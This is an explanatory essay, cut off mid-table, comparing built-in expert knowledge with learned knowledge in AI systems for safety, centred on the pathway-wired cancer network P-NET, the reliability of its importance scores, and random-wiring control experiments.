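# Building expert knowledge into AI systems or letting them learn it: what each does for safety

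## What it means to build expert knowledge into a model

Designers can give an AI system knowledge in two ways. They can build what experts already know into the system's structure, or they can let it learn from data. Most systems mix the two, and researchers have argued about the right mix since the early decades of the field. Much of that argument has been about performance. The question for safety is which parts of a system's behaviour people can rely on in advance and which parts they can check afterwards.

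Suppose researchers want to train a neural network to predict from the genes in a tumour whether a cancer will spread. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units joined by links, and training sets the strength of each link. Biologists keep databases of pathways, which are groups of genes that work together on one task in the cell, such as repairing DNA. To build in this knowledge, the researchers could link a gene to a pathway only if the database lists the gene in that pathway, as the designers of the cancer network P-NET did. Or they could link every gene to every unit in the next layer and let training determine which links matter.

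In the wired network, each unit has a name that a biologist can look up. But if the database leaves out a gene that takes part in a pathway, training on more patient data can't add the missing link. The free network has that link from the start, but its units have no names, and with few patients, training may settle on links that reflect chance patterns in the sample.

Built-in structure is any part of a system that its designers fix from expert knowledge and that training cannot change. It comes from a curated source: a database, rule set, formula or specification that people have compiled. An inherited error is a fault in the system's behaviour that goes back to something wrong, missing or outdated in that source. Coverage and precision describe how good the source is. Coverage is the share of true facts that the source contains, and precision is the share of its entries that are correct.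 A database that lists 600 of 1,000 real gene memberships and no false ones has perfect precision and a coverage of only 60%. (Precision applies to a checker too, as the share of the items it flags that really are wrong.)

Many curated sources are knowledge graphs, which store facts as nodes for things and labelled links for the relations between them. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) gives the example of a triple that joins "Argentina" to "WorldCup" by the link "WinnerOf". If the triple is read as naming the current champion, it becomes false when another team wins, and a system that relies on it will keep giving the old answer until someone edits the graph.

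### Five places to fix knowledge

Researchers add knowledge to learning systems at several points, not all of which fix the knowledge in place. In *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues sorted a large body of work by where the knowledge enters: the training data, the model's structure, the training objective, or a check on the final output. Simulated examples in the training data can shape what a model learns, but other data can outweigh them. Structure that training cannot change is in one of five places.

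- Internal wiring. Designers decide which units of a network may connect. The gene network is one case. Another is the convolutional network, common in image recognition, whose wiring reflects the knowledge that an object is the same object wherever in the picture it appears.
- Written formulas and rules. A hospital may compute a patient's risk from a fixed equation, or a program may hold rules of the form "if A, then B".
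- Limits on output. The model computes freely, but the software around it removes some outputs before they take effect. Constrained decoding does this to language models by blocking, at each step, every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break a given rule.
- A separate checker. The model gives an answer, and another component compares the answer with a curated source, then passes it, flags it or replaces it.
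- Interfaces between modules. Designers divide the system into parts and fix what one part may pass to the next. In a driverless car, one module might hand a list of nearby objects to another that plans the route. The planner cannot react to anything for which the list has no entry.

What unites these is that the system cannot trade them away. The contrast is clearest with the most common way of teaching a model some physics, which is to add a penalty to the training objective. Training then minimises a sum of three terms:

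total loss = λ₁ × (error on the data) + λ₂ × (complexity of the model) + λ₃ × (violation of the known law)

The designers choose the weights λ. In one application that von Rueden and colleagues describe, a model predicts the density of water in a lake, which must never decrease with depth. If the model predicts lighter water below heavier water, it receives a penalty proportional to λ₃. Training will still produce violations if they improve the fit to the data by more than the penalty. A large λ₃ makes violations rare on the training examples but guarantees nothing about lakes outside the training data. The penalty is therefore a preference, whereas a hard constraint is a limit that the system cannot cross whatever it has learned. For instance, a final step could sort the predicted densities so that they never decrease with depth.

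Lee (2025), in *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog*, makes the same distinction. A model that takes in explicit knowledge only through training remains neural at its core and gives no formal guarantee that it will respect a hard constraint. Engineers who join a neural model to an explicit component can sometimes preserve the guarantees that the component had on its own. Lee adds that there is no standard way to join them, and that conflicting components can interfere with each other and make training unstable.

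Some designs combine built-in knowledge with learning. In Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, a method from the 1990s, programmers translate rules into a network by turning each part of a rule into a unit and each dependency into a weighted link. They then add extra units, change all the weights slightly and train the network on data. The rules set the starting point for training, but the trained weights may no longer express them at all, so anyone who wants to know whether a rule still holds has to test for it.

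Even a true hard constraint guarantees only the condition its designers wrote down. A speed limiter can guarantee that a delivery robot stays at or below 6 km/h, but whether that speed is safe on an icy pavement depends on what the designers knew when they chose the limit.

### Predictability and auditability

People who favour built-in structure usually claim that it makes a system's behaviour easier to predict and easier to trace afterwards. These are separate properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

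Predictability is the extent to which people can say before deployment what a system will or will not do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5% over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. System A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is, so a simple curve with one variable forecasts each well. The failures of systems E and F follow no simple formula, and may have no pattern at all. An operator could avoid most of system A's failures by keeping it on straight roads, but could not tell which journeys to refuse with E or F, despite their having the same average performance.

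Predicting how a system will perform does not require understanding its mechanism. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an approach in which a second model learns from past results where the first tends to succeed, then predicts the outcome of a new case before the system runs. A fully learned system can therefore be predictable in this statistical sense. Built-in structure can provide a stronger but narrower guarantee about behaviour, which holds by construction and does not depend on past results.

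Auditability concerns what can be checked after a system has acted. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it more broadly, as whether an AI system can be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, meaning that information about the system is available, and from explainability, meaning that people can understand how the system works. According to the paper, auditors can examine a system that is neither transparent nor explainable if its developers kept documentation, traceable data and logs. But it also lists the opacity of large models among the main technical obstacles to auditing, so in practice auditability is not fully separate from transparency and explainability.

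A narrower sense is more useful for comparing designs. It is how far an outsider can find out why a system acted as it did and which part was responsible. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. Its proposed robot writes a timestamped record at every decision cycle, including the chosen action and the gap between intended and actual behaviour. A decision counts as traceable when a documented chain links every factor behind it to a specific sensor reading. If part of the chain is missing, a second score measures how much of it investigators can still reconstruct.

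A system can have either property without the other. If a robot controlled by one large learned network has a speed limiter, people know in advance that it will not exceed the limit, but they may be unable to explain why it swerved into a wall. Replacing the limiter with complete records of the kind just described would let investigators establish which reading led to which action in an accident, but they might still have no idea what the robot would do on a street it had never seen.

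### From expert systems to *The Bitter Lesson*

The balance between built-in and learned knowledge has shifted several times. In *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, part of a 2021 Stanford University report, AI100's panel of researchers compared the dispute to the nature-nurture debate. In the 1960s and 1970s, founders of the field such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general problem solvers. Expert systems, which are programs that hold specialists' knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules, overtook these in the 1980s.

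XCON was among the best-known expert systems. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to work out which components a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC took delivery of it in 1980. After seven years it had 6,200, and DEC's staff were changing about half of them every year, as Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is some 60 rules a week. XCON still configured computers satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, even though its developers had reported early on that refining and extending the rules was quite easy. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, largely to make maintenance easier.

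Anyone could read XCON's rules, but DEC still had trouble maintaining them. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, trace such problems to developers seldom specifying what function a rule performs. A reader can see what a rule does and still not know what it is for, or what else will change if somebody edits it. XCON also shows that a curated source needs continual upkeep. DEC kept bringing out new products, so the rules would soon have been out of date if nobody had updated them.

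In the 2010s, larger datasets and faster processors let general learning methods overtake hand-made ones. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), generalizes from this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. But in the long run, he says, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. In his view, breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

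Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing power. Researchers design for the computing power they have, but within a few years methods that can use far more of it overtake those that cannot.

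Sutton argues that knowledge and computation compete for researchers' time in practice, not that they are incompatible in principle. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few invariances, which are built-in structure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that all of AI's notable successes had needed a great deal of human ingenuity. The Stanford panel took a position in between and expected a return to specially designed components. It also suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending, which has not happened. Its point about scarce data has held up better. The panel noted that surgeons had performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants worldwide, and cheaper computing does not increase the number of cases a model can learn from.

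Large language models complicate the distinction between building knowledge in and letting a system learn it, because they learn enormous amounts of human knowledge from text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), suggested to Sutton that such a model could be the starting point for a system that then learns from its own experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this was because people get locked into it. A language model's knowledge still differs from XCON's rules, because nobody wrote it into the structure and further training can change it.

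*The Bitter Lesson* never mentions safety. In Sutton's examples, success means winning the game or recognising more speech than other systems, so a program that wins in a way nobody can foresee or explain still counts as a full success. Losing a game of Go also harms no one. These examples therefore support a claim about capability, but they don't settle whether a designer should give up some performance for a guarantee.

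Sutton took up safety six years later. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that agents which learn for long periods from their own experience will give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make such systems harder to interpret. They also argue against fixed design on safety grounds. A pre-programmed system can become badly suited to a changing world, whereas a learning agent could notice that hardware has failed, or that its behaviour is distressing people, and adjust. The agents they describe mostly did not yet exist, and Silver and Sutton grant that nothing guarantees perfect alignment with what people want. But XCON's maintainers had already met the problem with fixed systems in practice.

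### Why a wrong assumption costs more as data grows

Sutton's observation that built-in knowledge helps at first and hinders later has a counterpart in elementary statistics. Suppose an analyst wants to predict an outcome from 100 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The outcome is the sum of five of these measurements plus random noise with variance 1. The analyst does not know which five, and fits all 100 coefficients by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the total squared error on the training cases.

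A second analyst uses an expert's list of 20 measurements and ignores the other 80. The list contains four of the five measurements that matter, so its coverage is 80% and its precision is 20%.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected error for this situation, which they credit to earlier work by Breiman and Freedman. With n training cases and p measurements in the model, where p is at most n − 2, the expected squared error on a new case is

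(sum of the squared coefficients left out + noise variance) × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

No method can avoid the error from the noise, which has a variance of 1, so we subtract it and compare the excess error. With the list, p is 20 and the missing measurement has a coefficient of 1, so the excess error is (1 + 1) × (1 + 20/(n − 21)) − 1, or 1 + 40/(n − 21). Without the list, p is 100 and the model includes every measurement, so the excess error is 100/(n − 101). For scale, a predictor that always answered zero would have an excess error of 5.

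| Training cases | Faulty list (20 inputs, one missing) | No list (all 100 inputs) | Complete list (20 inputs, none missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.31 | 2.04 | 0.16 |
| 181 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With 150 cases, the faulty list is well worth using. That is too few cases to estimate 100 coefficients well, and dropping 80 of them reduces the error by more than the missing measurement adds. At 181 cases the two methods tie. At 1,000 the error with the list is more than nine times as large as the error without it, and at 10,000 it is about a hundred times as large. The ratio grows because the error of the model without the list keeps falling towards zero. The list's excess error also falls slightly with every additional case, but it can never fall below 1, because no amount of data can restore an input that the model is unable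 to use.

The 16 useless entries in the list are a fault of precision. They do harm only when data are scarce, since with enough cases the analyst can learn that their coefficients are close to zero. The missing entry is a fault of coverage, and the error it causes remains however much data the analyst has. This holds when the list only permits inputs. If an expert instead wrote a formula that fixed the coefficient of a useless measurement at 1, that false entry would also add a permanent error of 1.

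The last column of the table shows that the problem comes from what the list omits. A complete list has a lower error than the free model at every sample size shown, though by 10,000 cases both errors are too small to matter for most purposes. In a related comparison, Belkin and colleagues find that when an analyst adds inputs in order of their true importance, the lowest error comes from a model with no more inputs than training cases. Using every input gives the lowest error when inputs are chosen at random and the signal is strong compared with the noise.

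In real systems, the missing measurement may be correlated with some of those on the list, which could then partly substitute for it and reduce the lasting error. The formula assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training cases, which is often untrue once a system is in use.

The formula has a larger gap for safety, because it gives only an average. A system that is wrong by 1 unit in every case has a mean squared error of 1. So does a system that is exactly right in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and wrong by 100 units in the remaining one. If the output is a drug dose, the constant small error may do no harm, while the rare large one may kill a patient. A hard limit on the dose could prevent that death, but it would cause small errors for the few patients who need an unusual amount. Whether the limit is worth having depends on how bad the worst cases are and how often they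 occur, neither of which can be read from an average error.

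## A cancer network wired from a pathway database

P-NET is a neural network that uses the genetic changes in a prostate tumour to predict whether the cancer is primary, meaning still in the prostate, or has spread and stopped responding to hormone treatment. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) designed it so that every node stands for a gene or a pathway and every link for a relation biologists have already recorded. They expected this to improve predictions and give biologists a model they could read. They published their code, so other groups have been able to retrain the network and check both claims.

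The curated source is Reactome, a free database of human biology. Its curators describe single molecular reactions, group them into pathways, and place small pathways inside larger ones. For instance, glycolysis is part of glucose metabolism, which is part of carbohydrate metabolism, which is part of metabolism. According to *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the curators draw on a small set of authoritative papers for each process, look for at least two independent expert views of a reaction where possible, and have outside reviewers verify the result.

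### From a tumour's genes to a prediction

P-NET takes three inputs for each gene: whether it has a mutation, whether the tumour carries many extra copies of it (amplification), and whether the tumour has lost it (deletion). Each gene has one node in the next layer, and that node receives only the gene's three inputs. Five layers of pathways follow. A gene connects to a pathway only if Reactome lists the gene in that pathway, and a pathway connects to a broader one only if Reactome records the broader one as its parent. After each of these layers, an extra unit estimates the probability that the cancer is metastatic, and the final prediction is the average of these estimates.

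The network has about 71,000 weights, the link strengths that training adjusts. A dense network with the same nodes, where every node connects to every node in the next layer, would have more than 270 million.

To enforce the wiring, the software keeps two matrices of the same size for each layer. The weight matrix W holds the link strengths. The mask matrix M holds a 1 wherever Reactome records a link and a 0 everywhere else, and it never changes. The layer's output is

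y = tanh((M ∗ W)ᵀ x + b)

Here x is the layer's input, b is a learned offset for each node, ∗ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1.

In an invented example with three genes and two pathways, gene C takes part in DNA repair, but the curators have recorded it only under the cell cycle.

| Gene | Mask, DNA repair | Mask, cell cycle | Weight, DNA repair | Weight, cell cycle |
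|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If a, b and c are the values of the three gene nodes, the DNA repair node computes

tanh(0.8a − 0.5b + 0 × 0.9c + offset)

Neither the value of c nor the weight of 0.9 makes any difference, because the mask multiplies the weight by zero. Training cannot repair the omission for the same reason. It adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight would alter the network's error, and changing the 0.9 would not alter the error, so training on the data never adjusts it.

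Gene C can still affect the final prediction through the cell cycle node and through the network's direct estimate from the gene layer. A single missing link may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly while making the explanation wrong. If faults in gene C drive the cancer by disabling DNA repair, the network can only attribute their effect to the cell cycle. A gene that Reactome places in no pathway has no node, so the network cannot use it.

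There are many such genes. Li, Milacic and colleagues (2026) report in *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* that Reactome covered 11,694 of an estimated 20,533 human proteins (57%) in June 2026. It is growing slowly. Ragueneau and colleagues count 482 proteins added between September 2023 and September 2025. P-NET's mutation data cover 14,378 genes, but the network has nodes for only 9,229, so mutations in the others cannot affect its prediction about a tumour.

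False entries are easier to correct, because training can shrink the weight of any link that the mask permits. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues tested how reliably this happens in LEMBAS, another knowledge-wired network, which simulates signalling inside cells (*Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, 2026). They added 100 random false links to each model and trained 50 models for every combination of three datasets and three strengths of a penalty on large weights. In seven of the nine combinations, the false links ended up weaker overall than the links from the database. The two exceptions were the weaker penalties on one dataset, and one of these gave the best predictions for that dataset. Engineers who tune such a network only for accuracy may therefore leave false links in place.

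Some false entries come from the scientific literature. When Ragueneau and colleagues searched Reactome for retracted papers, they found 62 among some 39,800 references. The retractions affected 90 reactions, of which the curators revised 66 and removed 18. Those 90 are a small share of Reactome's more than 15,000 reactions, so missing entries look like a much larger problem than entries based on retracted work. But correcting Reactome does not correct a network built from an earlier release. Li and colleagues advise researchers to record which release they used, because the quarterly updates can change the results of an analysis.

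Elmarakeby and colleagues warn that P-NET encodes pathways "in a hardcoded way", which makes it dependent on the quality of the annotations, and they suggest trying other databases. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on networks of this kind and found surprisingly little work on how the choice of database affects the results.

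### How well P-NET predicts

The data came from 1,013 tumours, of which 680 were primary and 333 were metastatic and resistant to treatment. Elmarakeby and colleagues trained P-NET on about 80% of them and report an AUC of 0.93 on tumours not used in training. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen metastatic tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. P-NET classified 83% of the test tumours correctly, while calling every tumour primary would be right for about 67% of the full dataset. P-NET also did better than several standard methods, including logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees.

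The P-NET researchers tested whether the wiring helped by training a dense network with the same number of weights on samples of 100 to 811 tumours. P-NET had the higher average AUC at every sample size, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500 tumours. This fits the usual pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps most when data is scarce, but 811 tumours are too few to show whether the dense network would overtake P-NET with more data. A much larger dense network, with 14 million weights, also did worse than P-NET.

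These comparisons cannot show that Reactome's biology was responsible. A dense network with only 71,000 weights must have far fewer nodes than P-NET, so the two differ in shape as well as in built-in knowledge. To separate the effects, P-NET has to be compared with a network that has equally few links, placed at random.

P-NET was less accurate on tumours from other studies. For this test, the researchers trained two models on balanced samples of the original data and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were correct for 73% of the tumours in a group of primary cancers and 80% of those in a group of metastatic ones. Some of the mistakes may have been informative, because patients whose primary tumours P-NET wrongly scored as metastatic were more likely than others to have a biochemical recurrence, a sign in a blood test that the cancer has come back.

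Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, reran the published code, rewrote it with newer software, and obtained results consistent with the original. *PR-NET* (2024) reports worse results for P-NET, with an average AUC of 0.68 and a recall of 0.5 on five datasets that the models had not seen. A recall of 0.5 means that P-NET found only half of the cases it should have flagged. The paper introduces a competing network, so its authors stood to benefit if P-NET did poorly. Still, the drop in AUC from 0.93 suggests that the wiring did not prevent the usual loss of accuracy on new groups of patients.

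### Importance scores and the gene MDM4

To interpret the trained network, Elmarakeby and colleagues gave every node an importance score using DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for one tumour with its output for a reference input. DeepLIFT divides the difference among the nodes of a layer. If the output rises by 0.6, for example, one pathway might receive 0.5, another 0.2 and a third −0.1. The researchers then added up each node's scores over all the test tumours and took the absolute value of the total. A node that pushed the output strongly towards "metastatic" for half of the patients and equally strongly away from it for the rest would therefore score near zero.

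They also foresaw that nodes with many links might score too high, so they divided a node's score by its number of links if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average.

The top genes included AR, TP53, PTEN and RB1, all already linked to metastatic prostate cancer. MDM4 was less expected. Its protein can block p53, the tumour-suppressing protein encoded by TP53. MDM4 was amplified more often in the resistant tumours than in the primary ones. In an earlier experiment, prostate cancer cells that overproduced MDM4 resisted enzalutamide, a drug used against advanced prostate cancer. When the researchers disabled the gene in four prostate cancer cell lines, about 50–80% fewer cells were alive after 12 days than in the controls. A drug that inhibits both MDM4 and its relative MDM2 worked better on cell lines with intact TP53 than on those with a mutated copy.

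This is good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer cells, and P-NET led the researchers to it. It is weaker evidence that the network's nodes explain its predictions. The MDM4 node receives only MDM4's mutation and copy-number data, so its label is almost guaranteed to be accurate, unlike a pathway node's. Simply counting the amplified tumours in each group would also have revealed the difference between them. The gene-disabling experiment compared MDM4 with a neutral control rather than with genes P-NET had ranked low, so it cannot show how much more often high-ranked genes would pass the same test than low-ranked ones.

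### Three tests of the scores

A group that had already built similar networks ran one of the tests that followed P-NET. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) wired networks from databases of how proteins and genes regulate one another, and called them knowledge-primed neural networks (KPNNs). They found two faults using small simulated networks in which they knew the right answer.

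The first fault appeared when two nodes carried the same information. Each time the researchers retrained the network from new random starting weights, it relied more on one node or the other, so the importance of the two nodes was negatively correlated across retrainings (−0.79). A biologist who trained the network only once would have reported whichever node it happened to rely on more as the key regulator. Switching off randomly chosen nodes during training forced the network to use both, and the correlation rose to 0.99.

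The second fault came from the wiring. In another simulated network, one node in the upper layer had links to two lower nodes and its neighbour had links to eight. The researchers made every input equally good at predicting the answer, so the two nodes should have scored the same, but the one with eight links scored higher.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, then looked for both faults in P-NET.

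They first retrained it 50 times on the original data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. The data and wiring stayed the same, so any differences between the networks had to come from chance in training. All 50 predicted about as well as the published network. Many nodes kept similar scores, but a significant number did not, and in two of the pathway layers the published network's top node ranked second in the retrained networks. No seed is more correct than another, so the published ranking was just one of a range of equally good rankings. The instability was far worse in DTox, a knowledge-wired network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, where the correlation between two retrained networks' scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

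Next they replaced the tumour data with artificial inputs, marking all genes as mutated and amplified in every metastatic sample and none in every primary sample. Each gene now predicted the answer perfectly, so no gene or pathway was more informative than any other, and only the wiring could produce differences in importance that persisted across retrainings. Large differences still appeared, and the same nodes scored highest in every retraining. The nodes that ranked highest on the real data scored much higher there than on the artificial data, which suggests that the tumours contributed something to their rank. Many lower-ranked nodes scored at least as high on the artificial data as on the real data.

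For the third test they kept the real tumours but shuffled the "primary" and "metastatic" labels, so that the labels were unrelated to the genes. The networks learned nothing useful, with an AUC close to 0.5 on new tumours. Their importance scores were again consistent from one retraining to the next, and about as large as those from the real labels, although they should have had no pattern. They also had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real labels, compared with 0.25 for the artificial inputs. Together, the second and third tests show the effect of the wiring both when prediction is very easy and when it is impossible.

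Well-connected nodes score high in all these conditions because more of the signal has to pass through them. A broad pathway that thousands of genes can reach receives more information than one that ten genes can reach. Every node in the gene layer has the same three inputs, so the advantage there goes to genes that belong to many pathways and therefore have many routes to the output. DeepLIFT divides the change in output according to what flows through each node, so it gives well-connected nodes a large share whatever the network has learned, even if it has only memorised chance patterns in the training data.

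P-NET's correction did not remove this effect. That correction counts a node's direct links, but Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that the scores depended more on a node's position in the whole network, such as how many other nodes can reach it through paths of any length. A pathway with few direct links can still be the only route for a large part of the network.

Their alternative was to average each node's score over the retrained networks and subtract its average over the networks with shuffled labels. If a gene scored 5 with the real labels and 6 with shuffled ones, its corrected score would be about −1. (The actual procedure first puts the two sets of scores on a common scale.) A positive corrected score means the node matters more than its position alone would predict.

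AR, the gene for the receptor through which male hormones act on prostate cells, kept a strongly positive score. MDM4's score was less striking but still strongly positive, which agrees with the laboratory results. The score for TP53 became negative. This does not contradict the plentiful other evidence that TP53 matters in metastatic prostate cancer, but it shows that P-NET's high score added nothing to that evidence, because the gene takes part in so many processes that it would have scored high anyway. The subtraction could also hide a real effect if a gene is both well connected and important to the prediction.

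Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers from another dataset. The four diseases differ a good deal, so faithful explanations should differ too. But the uncorrected scores were similar, with correlations between cancers of 0.55 to 0.83. The correction lowered the correlations to between −0.02 and 0.47. A researcher who saw only the uncorrected scores might have concluded that the same pathways matter in all four cancers, when much of the similarity came from all four networks having the same wiring. The lower correlations don't prove that the corrected scores are right, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another also lowers correlations, and there are no known correct scores to compare them with.

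Such checks were rare. The two researchers reviewed 25 similar models and found one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and one whose developers had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels. The problem persists in later versions. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that gene rankings from a rebuilt P-NET were less stable than those from random forests, a simpler method with no built-in biology.

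### What a node's label establishes

A pathway node's label describes only which inputs the node may receive. Training sets the weights that determine what the node computes from those inputs, and it sets them only to improve the prediction of metastasis. P-NET's training objective does not measure whether the node called "DNA repair" tracks how well the tumour repairs its DNA.

In the invented example above, training might leave gene A's weight at 0.8 and shrink gene B's to almost zero. The DNA repair node would then carry almost the same information as gene A alone. Or training might combine the two genes in a way that predicts metastasis well but has no connection with DNA repair. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, suggest that nodes in such networks may hold mixtures of unrelated signals that don't match the biology the nodes are named after.

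Even the direction of a node's value is arbitrary. Suppose somebody reversed the sign of the DNA repair node's offset and of every weight leading into or out of it. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the changes would cancel, and the network would obey the same mask and make the same prediction for every patient. If a high value went with damaged repair genes before the change, a low value would afterward, and no amount of patient data could show which version was right.

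Pedersen and colleagues provide another reason for caution. They cut the number of biologically labelled layers from six to two, and P-NET predicted about as well as before. The broad pathways in the upper layers had names and importance scores, but they were not necessary for the prediction. A high score for one of them shows that this particular network sent its signal through that pathway.

The best evidence for the scores comes from P-NET's own developers. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) took real prostate tumour data, split the patients at random into two groups, and changed how often one chosen gene was mutated in one group, so they knew which gene P-NET should find. Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. When it did no better than chance, the ranks meant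 little, and a gene could rank higher just because mutations in it were common. So a gene's score can be informative if the model predicts well. But the experiment tested gene nodes, each of which receives only its own gene's data, and did not test whether a pathway node represents its pathway.

To test that, researchers would need to compare the node's value with a separate measurement of the pathway's activity in the same tumours. Elmarakeby and colleagues instead checked whether node values differed between primary and metastatic tumours, and found that they did, most of all in the highly ranked nodes. Any node that helps to separate the two groups would pass this check, even if its value didn't track the activity of the pathway it is named after.

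An auditor can use P-NET's wiring mainly to rule out influences with certainty. If the mask has a zero between gene C and the DNA repair node, gene C cannot have acted on that node directly, and the auditor can confirm this without running the network. A dense network allows no comparable check. Finding out what P-NET did compute requires testing it, as with any other neural network.

The answer can matter for individual patients. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a network built from a different biological source, a map of how genes interact in particular tissues. The two had similar overall accuracy, but their estimated probabilities of metastasis differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 test patients. The other network correctly classified some metastatic cancers that P-NET misclassified, and retraining from new random starting points did not remove the disagreement. Both networks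 used curated knowledge of the same biology, and a doctor could not have told from their node names which one to believe.

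## Pathway networks compared with random wiring

P-NET's advantage over dense networks could come from the biology in Reactome or from having fewer links. To find out which, researchers build a random-wiring control, a copy of the network with the same number of links placed at random. They then train both networks on the same data and compare them.

The random-wiring control is useful because people cite the success of pathway networks in support of three claims, each of which could be true without the others: sparse networks (those with few links) predict better than dense ones; the curated links predict better than other links would; and the curated links improve the network's explanations.

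Few developers compare their pathway network with another biologically informed design. Selby and colleagues found this comparison in only 22 of the 86 papers they reviewed, whereas 56 papers compared a pathway network with methods other than neural networks and 54 with ordinary neural networks. Selby and colleagues concluded that pathway networks predict about as well as denser ones, but warned that some dense baselines may be too easy to beat, because they merge all types of data at the input and performance can depend on where the merging happens.

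### How to scramble a pathway network

In the invented example with genes A, B and C, the DNA repair node has links from A and B, and the cell cycle node has links from B and C. A scrambled copy might link A and C to DNA repair, and A and B to the cell cycle, so each pathway still has two links. Each pathway can be linked to any of three pairs of genes, so nine wirings are possible, including the original. With thousands of genes, the chance of getting the original wiring again is negligible.

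Caranzano and colleagues state the rule in terms of the mask. If aᵢⱼ is the mask's entry for gene i and pathway j, the size of pathway j is

dⱼ = a₁ⱼ + a₂ⱼ + … + aₙⱼ

where n is the number of genes. The scramble picks at random from all masks in which every dⱼ stays the same.

This scrambling rule preserves the size of each pathway but not the number of pathways each gene belongs to, which varies widely in real databases. In PASNet, a network that predicts cancer survival, genes belong to 6.5 pathways on average but the median is 4, because a few genes belong to many. Scrambling moves most genes closer to the average, so the network loses its highly connected genes as well as the real pathway memberships. If the scrambled network does worse, either loss could be the cause.

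A randomly rewired network can outperform the original because the scrambling happened to add useful connections. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated foraging agents whose networks followed a fruit fly's connectome, the map of connections between its neurons. In the real wiring, 0.012% of the output from the smell system goes straight to the groups of neurons that control movement. Two standard scrambling methods raised this to more than 10%. When Park added the same shortcut to the real wiring, the agents foraged better in all ten trials. Rewiring the same region without creating shortcuts made almost no difference. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the apparent benefit of real wiring changed as the controls became stricter.

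### Fifteen published networks

The largest test of this kind on pathway networks is by Caranzano and colleagues. They list 20 networks, most built from the Reactome or KEGG databases. They describe all 20 as having public code, but two of the repositories contained no code, and three other networks lacked usable data. That left 15, including P-NET.

Caranzano's group trained both versions of each network 20 times, each time on a new random 80% of the samples, and tested them on the rest. Both versions used the same training settings, which either the group or the original developers had chosen for the biological version, so any bias from the settings would favour that version.

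None of the 15 networks did significantly better with its biological wiring than with random wiring. Twelve showed no significant difference, and the other three did better with random wiring. The table gives the average scores for those three and three of the others.

| Network | Prediction | Measure | Pathway wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
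| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| pathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 (significant) |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 (significant) |
| MPVNN | Survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 (significant) |

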